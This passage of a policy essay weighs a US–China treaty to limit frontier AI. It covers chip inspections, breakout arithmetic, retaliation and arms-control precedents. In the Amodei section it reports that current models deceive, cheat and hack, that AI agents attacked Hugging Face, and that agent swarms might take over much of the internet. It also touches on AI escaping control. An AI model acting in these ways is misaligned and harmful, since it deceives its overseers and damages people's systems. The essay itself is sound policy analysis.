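China produces few advanced chips, about 2 per cent of American firms' output by McGuire's estimate, which limits the danger for now. Suppose the United States had the equivalent of ten million advanced chips and China had 200,000. If inspectors overlooked 1 per cent of the chips in each country, China could hide 2,000 and the United States 100,000. On these invented figures, Beijing would have more reason than Washington to worry about undetected cheating, though American critics usually ask whether Washington could catch Beijing.

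### Models that improve without new training

A model can get better results after its training ends if it spends longer on each problem, uses other software or works with many copies of itself. The draft treaty limits some later improvement by banning further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ operations. But its definition of the methods behind frontier models excludes methods that don't change the model's parameters, such as better instructions. A developer could therefore make a model considerably more useful without breaking the rule.

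If an agreement limited only how companies train models, inspectors would find no violation in how companies use them. Governments would have to limit use as well. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring all use of the model there. That would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and customers might reasonably object.

The most troubling use of a permitted model would be AI research. A company could ask the model to look for better algorithms, and from outside this would look like any other programming work. Inspectors would have to know what the model was doing, not just how much computing it used, so Dario Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would probably be harder to verify than a ceiling on training.

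### What governments have accepted before

Past agreements give some idea of how much inspection governments will tolerate. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 into four groups by how compliance is overseen. Some agreements have an independent body that checks compliance, some rely on governments to report on themselves, and some only let governments raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 per cent have no oversight.

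Governments created 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s. One of the last two, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

These figures are discouraging for anyone who wants an AI treaty with inspectors, but they come from a two-day research event and give a minor agreement the same weight as a major one. They also leave out every agreement that governments refused to sign because they couldn't verify compliance. The 40 per cent shows that governments sometimes accept a limit without oversight, but not that they would do so for a technology they considered decisive.

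Wan and colleagues say that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides are very vulnerable, though they don't conclude that it is impossible. Trust seems less important here than vulnerability, since governments that fully trusted each other wouldn't need inspectors. Elsewhere they argue, more convincingly, that the most durable verification systems appeared when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. The United States and China could reach that position over AI, but only if both governments came to believe the warnings about it.

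### Cannot, cannot yet, or will not be allowed

Critics who call limits on AI development "impossible to verify" may mean that no method could ever verify them, that nobody can verify them yet, or that governments will not allow the inspections. They need different evidence for each of these claims.

Limits on ideas in researchers' heads and on experiments using a few chips are almost impossible to verify, but nobody has shown that limits on the largest training runs can't be verified. The standard should be effective verification, not perfect detection. When US Secretary of State George Shultz defended a missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1988, he said, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," but argued that several layers of checks made the treaty's verification effective. Whether an AI agreement could meet that standard depends on how much harm a missed violation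 would do.

There is good evidence that the limits in a broad agreement cannot yet be verified. McGuire would be right to warn a president against signing MIRI's treaty this year in the belief that inspectors could enforce it. But he goes too far when he says "any agreement", because inspectors could already visit declared data centres and count the chips. A modest deal to declare the largest data centres would give both countries practice at verification, though it wouldn't limit how the chips were used.

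Whether governments will allow inspections is a political question that better sensors can't settle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one. That openness can change. The summary of Vaynman's latest book in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) says that uncertainty from domestic political changes, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

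Neither government is publicly known to have offered to let the other's inspectors into an AI data centre. A small trial would be more informative than further argument about Chinese intentions. Each country could choose one commercial data centre with no military work, let the other side count the chips and attach agreed sensors, and have its own engineers try to fool these checks. McGuire's case would be much stronger if Beijing refused the trial, but if Washington refused, Americans could no longer blame the lack of verification on China alone.

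## How much could a cheater gain before the other side responds?

Even good inspectors might need months to find a violation, and the violator would keep working until they did. The harm depends on how far behind the violator was at the start, how fast it can work in secret, and how long the other side takes to find out. Arms control specialists use the word *breakout* for leaving an agreement, openly or secretly, to gain a decisive lead before the rival can respond.

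### How far ahead is the United States?

In May 2026, McGuire put the American lead at eight months, without explaining how he measured it. Most published measurements instead compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, so this is a fair but inexact substitute for comparing China with the United States.

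Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. On the same index, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, a level that Google's American model Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. These scores have margins of error several points wide.

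In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so China seemed to be catching up, at least in hacking. But AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the big jumps that American companies made in April.

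Later tests suggest they haven't done so quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October, using its own index. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers also found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

The true lead may be larger than public scores suggest. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's index had the same bias, its four months would become nearly eight, which is McGuire's figure. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models. Eight months is therefore a reasonable number for an example, but it isn't a measurement.

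### Gaining months in secret

Suppose both countries stop with the United States eight months ahead, and China then continues in secret at a quarter of its normal pace. Inspectors catch it after twelve months, when it has made three months of progress. American companies need another two months to restart, and China works at full pace during that time because it has nothing left to hide. China has then gained five months in total and is still three months behind.

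If China could hide a project running at full pace, it would gain 12 + 2 = 14 months and end up six months ahead. The United States would then have lost its lead because of the same treaty, with the same inspectors.

More generally, if L is the lead at the start, v the cheater's secret pace as a fraction of normal, D the detection delay and R the time needed to restart, the remaining lead is

L − (vD + R).

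The lead disappears when D reaches (L − R)/v. The table shows this limit for a two-month restart. The 18-month row uses the low end of McGuire's estimate of the lead the United States could have if it tightened its chip controls.

| US lead at the start | Quarter pace | Half pace | Full pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 8 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
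| 18 months | 64 months | 32 months | 16 months |

The pace of a secret project is the hardest quantity to estimate. McGuire's figure that China makes about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms covers only production, and Chinese developers also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. If inspectors tracked most of the American chips, a secret project would have to rely on those they had missed and on diverted Chinese chips, so it probably couldn't run at full pace today. But it could run at much more than 2 per cent of full pace, because progress doesn't rise in proportion to the number of chips. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with far less computing power than their American rivals.

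The first eight months of progress would also be easier for a secret project than the next six, because it could learn from existing American models and methods until it caught up. After that, it would have nothing new to copy, because the Americans would have stopped. A cheater who stole the weights of the best American model would erase the lead at once.

The two-month restart is also a guess. If American companies had broken up their research teams and needed six months to restart, the slow cheater would gain 3 + 6 = 9 months and finish a month ahead. Against a cheater this slow, shortening the restart by one month reduces the gain as much as finding the violation four months sooner.

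By this arithmetic, China has more to fear from cheating than the United States does. If the United States cheated at full pace for 12 months and China then took two months to restart, the American lead would grow from eight months to 22.

### When progress speeds itself up

All of this assumes that a month of work always produces the same amount of progress. Recursive self-improvement would make that assumption false. Scher and colleagues think that once AI does AI research, the feedback might produce superintelligence within months or a couple of years.

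Suppose the secret project again starts at a quarter of the normal pace, but its pace doubles every three months. In a year it makes 0.75 + 1.5 + 3 + 6 = 11.25 months of normal progress. By then it is running at four times the normal pace, so it gains another eight months of progress while the Americans restart. It ends up more than eleven months ahead, whereas the steady cheater ended up three months behind.

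If inspectors had caught the same project after six months, it would have gained only 2.25 months, plus two more during the restart, leaving the United States almost four months ahead. The second six months of delay reduced the US lead by fifteen months, whereas a cheater advancing at a steady pace would have reduced it by six weeks in that time.

Nobody knows whether AI research will accelerate like this, and a project short of chips might never reach the point where the acceleration starts. But the example shows why the level of a limit matters as well as the quality of the inspections. If both countries stopped well short of self-improving AI, a cheater would need a long time to reach it, and inspectors could use that time to find the cheater. If they stopped just short of it, a delay of a few months in finding the cheater could be too long.

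### Would the fear of retaliation be enough?

A government deciding whether to cheat also has to think about what happens after it gets caught. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing alone scored 90, mutual restraint 70 and a mutual race 48. Suppose the two governments face the same choice repeatedly, and each will race in every later period once it discovers the other has cheated. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one.

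An honest government gets 70 in every period. A cheater gets 90 until the other side notices, then 48 from then on. If that takes one period, honesty pays when

70 ≥ 90(1 − δ) + 48δ,

which means that δ must be at least 0.48. If detection takes three periods, the cheater collects 90 three times, so δ³ has to be at least 0.48 and δ at least 0.78. A patient government, with δ at 0.9, would still stay honest if detection took seven periods. With δ at 0.6, it would cheat if detection took even two.

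A leader who expects to lose office soon, or who thinks the agreement will collapse anyway, has a low δ. Inspectors can't raise δ, but they can compensate for a low one by finding violations sooner.

The threat to race is believable because a government whose rival is cheating scores 48 by racing and 18 by holding back. A threat to race permanently is less believable. Both governments would do better by returning to mutual restraint, where each scores 70, so a cheater might reasonably hope to be forgiven after an apology.

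Retaliation can't deter a cheater if one violation wins for good, as with Fearon's gunslingers. The cheater would then score 90 in every later period too, and no value of δ would make 70 the better choice. The scores also fit a repeated contest only loosely, because they came from a race that happens once and might end in catastrophe.

### After detection, what?

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that advocates of arms control worried too much about catching cheaters and too little about what came next. He studied the problem for RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) and published "After Detection—What?" in Foreign Affairs in January 1961. As Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Iklé argued that a government won't mind getting caught if it expects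 to discourage, evade or absorb the response.

Iklé distinguished responses that restore the military balance from responses that punish. Restoring the balance is a weak threat, because the cheater gains if nobody notices and loses nothing if somebody does. He summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". An AI cheater could gain despite being caught. The slow cheater in the example keeps the five months it gained, so it ends up three months behind instead of eight.

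Iklé argued that to deter violations, a country must be visibly ready to spend more on defence and risk fiercer military competition. He doubted that governments would sustain this, since the injured country often has other policies it doesn't want to endanger, and international attention soon fades. Forty years later, Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance, apart from those where the regime changed, as in Russia.

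For example, in July 1983 an American satellite spotted the huge Krasnoyarsk radar under construction in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because one in the interior could help run a nationwide missile defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that by March 1985 the Reagan administration had publicly accused Moscow of violating treaties but had done nothing about it. Pentagon officials wanted to commit offsetting violations, the arms control agency wanted old charges settled before any new agreement, and the State Department wanted clearer treaty language.

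Five years after the radar was discovered, a Pentagon-led study of how to respond was still unfinished (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). Soviet officials had known for some time that the radar contradicted the ABM Treaty, as Vitaly Katayev acknowledged in an internal note of December 1986, which George Washington University has published. Moscow stopped building the radar in October 1988 and admitted the violation a year later (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Workers began to take it down only around May 1990 (Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990). Washington had made its removal a condition for a new treaty on strategic weapons, and Gorbachev's desire for that treaty probably influenced Moscow more than any threat did.

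The dispute over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended worse. The treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russia first tested a new cruise missile from a fixed launcher to a range of more than 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

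According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials had noticed suspicious activity by 2008. They raised it with Moscow in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. Russia denied the violation throughout and deployed the disputed missile in December 2016. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, eleven years after its first suspicions. Its military response until then was small. Congress approved $48 million for fiscal 2019 for research on similar American missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis*.

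American officials had a reasonable excuse for their patience in both cases. The head of the arms control agency said in 1985 that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security, and Defence Secretary James Mattis said in 2017 that the new missile would not give Russia a significant military advantage. A secret AI project might alarm them much more. But they were also slow because they disagreed among themselves and wanted to save the treaties, and both could slow a response to China too.

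Even a fairly short argument in Washington could let a slow cheater erase the American lead. If the US government took a year to act on proof while China continued at a quarter of normal pace, China would gain 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 months, which is the entire lead. A treaty could shorten the delay by letting either side resume work as soon as the other refused an inspection, without proving a violation. But then an honest dispute about access, or a false alarm, could end the agreement.

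### What could Washington do?

American companies could resume work, which is the quickest response and needs nobody's consent. But it lets the cheater keep what it gained and restarts the race with the two countries closer together. If precautions shrink in proportion to the lead, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a drop in the lead from eight months to three would reduce precautions by more than half. Leaving an agreement also frees the cheater to do openly what it had done in secret. Two members of Congress, Adam Smith and Jim Cooper, objected to leaving the INF Treaty for this reason, saying that withdrawal would give Russia a "free pass" (Woolf (2019), in *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*).

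Tighter export controls would come closer to the punishment Iklé had in mind. McGuire thinks they could widen the American lead to between 18 and 24 months, which would leave China worse off than before it cheated. But they would take effect slowly because chips already in China would keep working. The controls would also need help from other countries that make chips and chipmaking tools, and those governments would want convincing evidence of cheating. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to persuade its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, and that many of them trusted American evidence less afterwards.

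McGuire's plan to tighten the controls before any agreement would give inspectors more time, as the table shows, but Washington could then no longer threaten to impose those controls if China cheated. He doesn't say what other reprisal China would have to fear. Washington could instead hold some controls back as a threat, but its lead would then be smaller when the agreement began.

The harshest response is sabotage, the threat behind the "mutual assured AI malfunction" that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes increasingly severe attacks, from hacking and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or the chip supply chain. Unlike the other responses, sabotage could quickly undo a cheater's gains. In the first example, an attack that set the secret project back by five months would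 restore the original lead.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that a government could miss a rival's approach to dominance, or mistake ordinary work for it and attack without cause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI companies may become much better at resisting hacking and other covert sabotage. Governments could then threaten only missile strikes, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

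AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that powerful states would see a rival with sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, whatever it promised. This is a good reason to expect states to threaten such a rival, with or without a treaty, but a weaker reason to expect those threats to keep the peace. The draft by Scher and colleagues keeps disruption as a last resort, after diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, but they intend these measures mainly for countries outside the agreement. The United States and China would both sit on its governing council, so if one cheated, the other would have to decide for itself how strongly to respond.

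With inspections, each government would know more about what the other was doing. That would make sabotage less likely to start by mistake, but it would also help each government choose targets.

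## Would restraint hand the advantage to authoritarian states?

Some critics would accept inspections, and even a smaller American lead, if the other country were Japan. They object to China's system of government because a one-party state with the most powerful AI might dominate other countries and become impossible to remove from power at home. To these critics, who leads in AI matters as much as how safely it is built.

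### From the free world to the entente

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to build it. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of the series, describes his particular fear that China could use superintelligence to set up a stable worldwide totalitarian regime.

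Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" the same year, a coalition of democracies that would use its lead in AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that joined. He developed the idea in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he imagines 100 million AI "geniuses" in a data centre, of whom 10 million could work on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. He thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Coalition members would share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries and reject AI-powered repression. Ideally, every country would eventually join.

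Amodei also thinks AI could remove an old limit on tyranny, the need for people to carry out a ruler's orders. A fully automated drone army might follow an unlawful order that trained soldiers may refuse.

To dominate other countries, China would need AI much better than theirs, so a deal that let it overtake the United States could make that more likely. But China doesn't need to lead the world in AI to watch its own citizens, because models well behind the frontier can read messages and recognise faces. A ceiling on training wouldn't change China's ability to do this.

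### What changed Amodei's mind

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Eight months later he called for slower development while still holding that fear.

In his September essay, Amodei writes that when people first proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could barely act on their own, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, which gives researchers something to study. He came to see the extra time as worthwhile because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to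 twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He still thinks a Chinese lead would pose grave danger, for two reasons quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Democracies can therefore slow down on their own only by as much as they lead.

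Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, fairly objects that Amodei never says what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. He also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI will obey whichever government owns it. This seems less fair, because the passage he quotes also covers the case where the AI escapes control. But that case has little to do with authoritarianism, since a careless American company would be just as dangerous.

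It is hard to fear a Chinese lead this much and also believe that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. Suppose Chinese developers reach each level of ability eight months after American ones. If AI lets both countries work at four times the normal pace and the delay stays the same, China will be 32 months of normal progress behind, which is close to the gap in Amodei's comparison between the Marines and the swordsmen. If a speed limit holds both countries to one and a half times the normal pace, China will be only 12 months behind. By Amodei's own comparison, the United States would therefore give up its chance of overwhelming superiority.

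The United States would keep its protection against Chinese superiority, because the same speed limit would shrink China's advantage if China were eight months ahead. The two claims are consistent if Amodei mainly wants to prevent a dictatorship from dominating democracies, but they are hard to reconcile with the entente, which was supposed to put democracies in a dominant position.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* identifies another tension in Amodei's call for the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The column applies the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a front-runner may pause while the laggard races, and argues that the laggard stops when it comes to fear a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The column has a point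 about persuading Beijing, but chip controls also protect the United States if persuasion fails, and Amodei clearly wants that protection.

### Would only one side get caught?

A treaty might also constrain democracies more than dictatorships. If an American company broke it, an employee could tell a newspaper, and a court could order the company to stop. A one-party state could break the treaty while claiming to comply, censor the press and jail anyone who talked.

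The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling for tools to pace AI development. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI and then gave interviews to Fox and CNN. It seems unlikely that a DeepSeek engineer would do the same on Chinese state television.

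Secret government work is a harder test. The US National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk under orders that a secret court began approving in 2006. The public first saw one of those orders in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked it. Seven years is better than the seventeen that passed before Vladimir Pasechnik defected from the Soviet bioweapons programme, but still far too long for an AI agreement. The court was no protection against this secrecy, since it had approved the programme.

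Beijing doesn't regard Washington as the honest party. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times accusing Amodei of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Chinese officials who remember the Iran nuclear deal may also worry less about secret American cheating than about the next election, since a free press could expose a new president's breach of an agreement but couldn't prevent it.

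Inspection would narrow the difference between the two countries' chances of hiding a violation. Suppose, for illustration, that insiders would expose half of all American violations in time but only 5 per cent of Chinese ones. If inspectors caught four-fifths of whatever insiders missed in either country, the share of violations that go undiscovered would fall from 50 to 10 per cent in the United States and from 95 to 19 per cent in China. Chinese violations would still be nearly twice as likely to go undiscovered, but the gap would shrink from 45 percentage points to nine.

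That assumes inspectors work equally well in both countries. They might if they counted chips and read power meters, but they would learn less from interviewing frightened staff. If inspectors in China caught only three-fifths of the violations that insiders missed, 38 per cent of all Chinese violations would go undetected. An American negotiator should therefore want an agreement that relies more on checking equipment than on what people report.

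The treaty drafts also try to protect whistleblowers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would void any contract terms that stopped staff from reporting violations, treat retaliation as a breach of the treaty, and require members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. It would also give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. In China, inspectors would probably help more than asylum, which is useful only to someone who can get out.

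*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that countries won't trust each other to enforce an agreement at home. A treaty designed for that distrust would not give China any special benefit of the doubt or democracies any special credit for openness.

### Dean Ball's five questions

Another objection is that enforcement would make democracies behave more like China. In March 2026 Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, asked five questions of people who want a US–China deal to pause or stop AI. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reprints them. The published drafts answer some of them.

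The drafts offer no test for when the pause can end. The agreement by Scher and colleagues would last until conditions are "no longer catastrophically dangerous", which leaves open what counts as dangerous. Under the draft treaty, the agency's executive council could raise the training ceiling by majority vote, but lifting the ban on superintelligence would take an amendment that every member agrees to.

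The make-up of this council strengthens the argument that restraint would give authoritarian states an advantage. China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France would have permanent seats, and ten other countries would fill elected seats distributed by region. Democracies would not be guaranteed a majority, and the United States would have no veto over the ceiling.

Ball also asks what happens if one side thinks the conditions for ending the pause have been met and the other doesn't. A dissatisfied country could leave the treaty on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still attack its AI facilities afterwards. These terms make sense if the only reason to leave is to build superintelligence, but much less sense if the United States wants to leave because China has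 cheated, since it would have to disarm before it left. In a two-country deal, the governments could agree on a fixed term that both had to renew, though each would then have a reason to prepare for its expiry.

**Would Americans need capital controls?** Ball worries that US investors would pay for chip factories and laboratories in other countries. Under the draft treaty, members could not fund banned research and would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. The text doesn't specify whether an American pension fund could buy shares in a foreign data centre. Governments would probably need a law against such investments, but it could be narrow. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have prohibited some American investments in Chinese chip and AI companies without restricting capital in general.

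**Would researchers lose their passports?** The draft treaty has no travel ban, but its agency could interview people who had worked on restricted research and monitor their jobs and whereabouts. The treaty would also forbid members to help with banned research by teaching or publishing it. That could conflict with free speech in the United States, where the law is unsettled, according to the treaty's annotations. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

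The annotations also cite a gentler precedent from after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Western governments paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad. AI researchers earn much more than Soviet physicists did, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people matter, so governments could afford to try.

Some methods of enforcing mutual restraint are ones that autocracies use. During a challenge inspection, officials from another member country could search people and vehicles leaving the site, so a Chinese official might search an American engineer in Virginia. Some opponents of a pause also fear that the authority needed to enforce it worldwide could become a permanent tyranny.

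How illiberal a limit has to be depends on what it covers. Enforcing a ceiling on large training runs requires inspectors to watch a fairly small number of buildings, while enforcing a ban on research requires them to watch people and what they write. Ball's sharpest questions therefore apply mainly to the research ban. Governments could agree on a ceiling without one, but better algorithms would then gradually make the ceiling less effective.

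Racing can also restrict liberty. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A government that thinks it is in a race for survival may well restrict its researchers too. A fair assessment would compare the controls a treaty needs with those a race would bring, but nobody has done this carefully.

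**Shouldn't the whole world sign?** Both drafts in effect call for this. Scher and colleagues list non-member countries and secret projects by member states among the main ways the agreement could fail. They would begin with transparency measures among a few countries and build up to the full agreement. Ball would accept leaving out a country like Vanuatu, but any country able to host large data centres would have to join.

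### Moving the work elsewhere

If the two leading countries stop developing powerful AI, the work may move elsewhere. Researchers who care least about safety would have the most reason to emigrate, investors would follow them, and an ambitious government might offer cheap electricity and little oversight. The next powerful AI could then come from a country with weaker rules than either the United States or China.

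Some AI activity already shifts to third countries under export controls, and both people and code can move in a day. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Huawei has also bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government.

Controlling chips is the best protection against displacement, because few countries can make them, but how well it works depends on the treaty's ceiling. A third country with 50,000 advanced chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours, but would need 19 months to reach 10²⁷. With a very low ceiling, members would therefore have to keep even modest clusters out of non-member countries. With a higher one, they could tolerate such clusters for a while, but more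 dangerous AI would also remain legal.

Displacing AI research from the US and China wouldn't necessarily favour dictatorships, since India or France could attract the researchers as easily as an absolute monarchy could. The displacement depends on whether other countries accept the rules. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that countries outside the US–China contest could have less influence over rules that affect them. A government with no say in the rules has less reason to turn away a profitable laboratory.

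China could also use a training limit to spread its existing open models, whose adoption in the developing world already gives Beijing huge leverage, according to Leavy. This is a real drawback of restraint, though customers can replace a foreign chatbot more easily than a country could resist superintelligent military drones.

### Does the builder's nationality matter?

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the entente strategy is against American national security interests, whatever one thinks of China. If nobody can control AGI, it won't serve democracy just because Californians built it, and China's leaders would lose their power to it along with everyone else.

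His conclusion follows if control is impossible, but if control is only uncertain, it still matters which country wins. On the earlier scores, an American victory is worth 100 to the United States, a Chinese victory 20 and loss of control 0. Suppose that if both countries race, the United States has an 80 per cent chance of finishing first, and whoever finishes first has a 70 per cent chance of keeping control. Racing is then worth 0.7 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20), or about 59. If restraint cuts the American chance of finishing first to 60 per cent, restraint is still the better choice if it raises the chance of control to at least 87 per cent. If a Chinese victory were as bad as losing control, the chance of control would have to reach just over 93 per cent.

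These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate what Aschenbrenner and Tegmark disagree about. Aschenbrenner thinks a Chinese victory would be close to the worst possible outcome and that engineers can probably solve the control problem. Tegmark thinks they won't solve it in time. Someone whose view falls between theirs has to ask how much safety a slowdown adds for each point of advantage lost.

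Tegmark also expects both governments to stop uncontrollable AI out of self-interest. But Hanania points out in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* that the Chinese state hasn't tried to slow AI research, though it readily uses force to suppress anything it considers harmful. The Chinese version of one video game trailer even blurred out smoking and dancing. Perhaps China's leaders don't believe the warnings about AI, or think their companies are too far behind for the warnings to matter yet. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. For now, its behaviour counts against Tegmark's prediction, but it doesn't affect his point about nationality.

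### Power inside democracies

The case for a democratic lead also assumes that the winner stays democratic. Yet Amodei himself warns in his June essay that AI could let an elected government entrench itself, or let companies take on the powers of a state, as the East India Company did. He doesn't think either governments or companies can safely have full control of AI this powerful. According to The Decoder, he also wants democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

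His critics think this doesn't go far enough. The magazine Current Affairs accuses him of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm a United States it considers dangerous under Trump. A US victory isn't necessarily a victory for democracy if a president, whether Trump or anyone else, can use AI to escape oversight by the courts and Congress.

This reply assumes that restraint would spread power more widely than a race would, which depends on who runs the restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but asks whether the AI industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected similarly to Amodei's plan for companies to coordinate under an antitrust waiver. In a response to the essay, quoted by The Times of Israel,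 he wrote that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set the limits. Those limits could also protect today's leading companies from new competitors. Public rules that courts and legislatures can change would answer some of these objections, though they take longer to write than a private agreement among chief executives.

### Stopping while ahead

Agreeing to limits while the United States leads may preserve its lead. Amodei says coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Suppose China is eight months behind and both countries halve their pace. China would then take 16 months to reach American companies' current level, so the lead would be longer in calendar time even though the gap in ability stayed the same.

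This works for a speed limit that slows both countries in proportion, but not for a fixed ceiling that Chinese developers haven't yet reached. It also assumes that Beijing would sign, and that China wouldn't use the extra months to build chip factories or copy American methods. Amodei wants to keep the export controls because of that second risk.

That last assumption is the weakest, because the argument that reassures Americans also alarms Chinese officials. Amodei wants democracies to hold a lead "as large as possible", NDTV reports, and Chinese negotiators can read that too. His position has also moved over the year. In June, Anthropic floated "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development but gave few specifics, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. By November, Amodei was calling a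 pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", though he still wanted talks with China on safety.

Beijing might accept a limit that left it behind the United States if it came to fear AI more than being second, or if Washington offered it something in return. Otherwise, the United States will probably have to choose between protecting its lead and getting China to sign.
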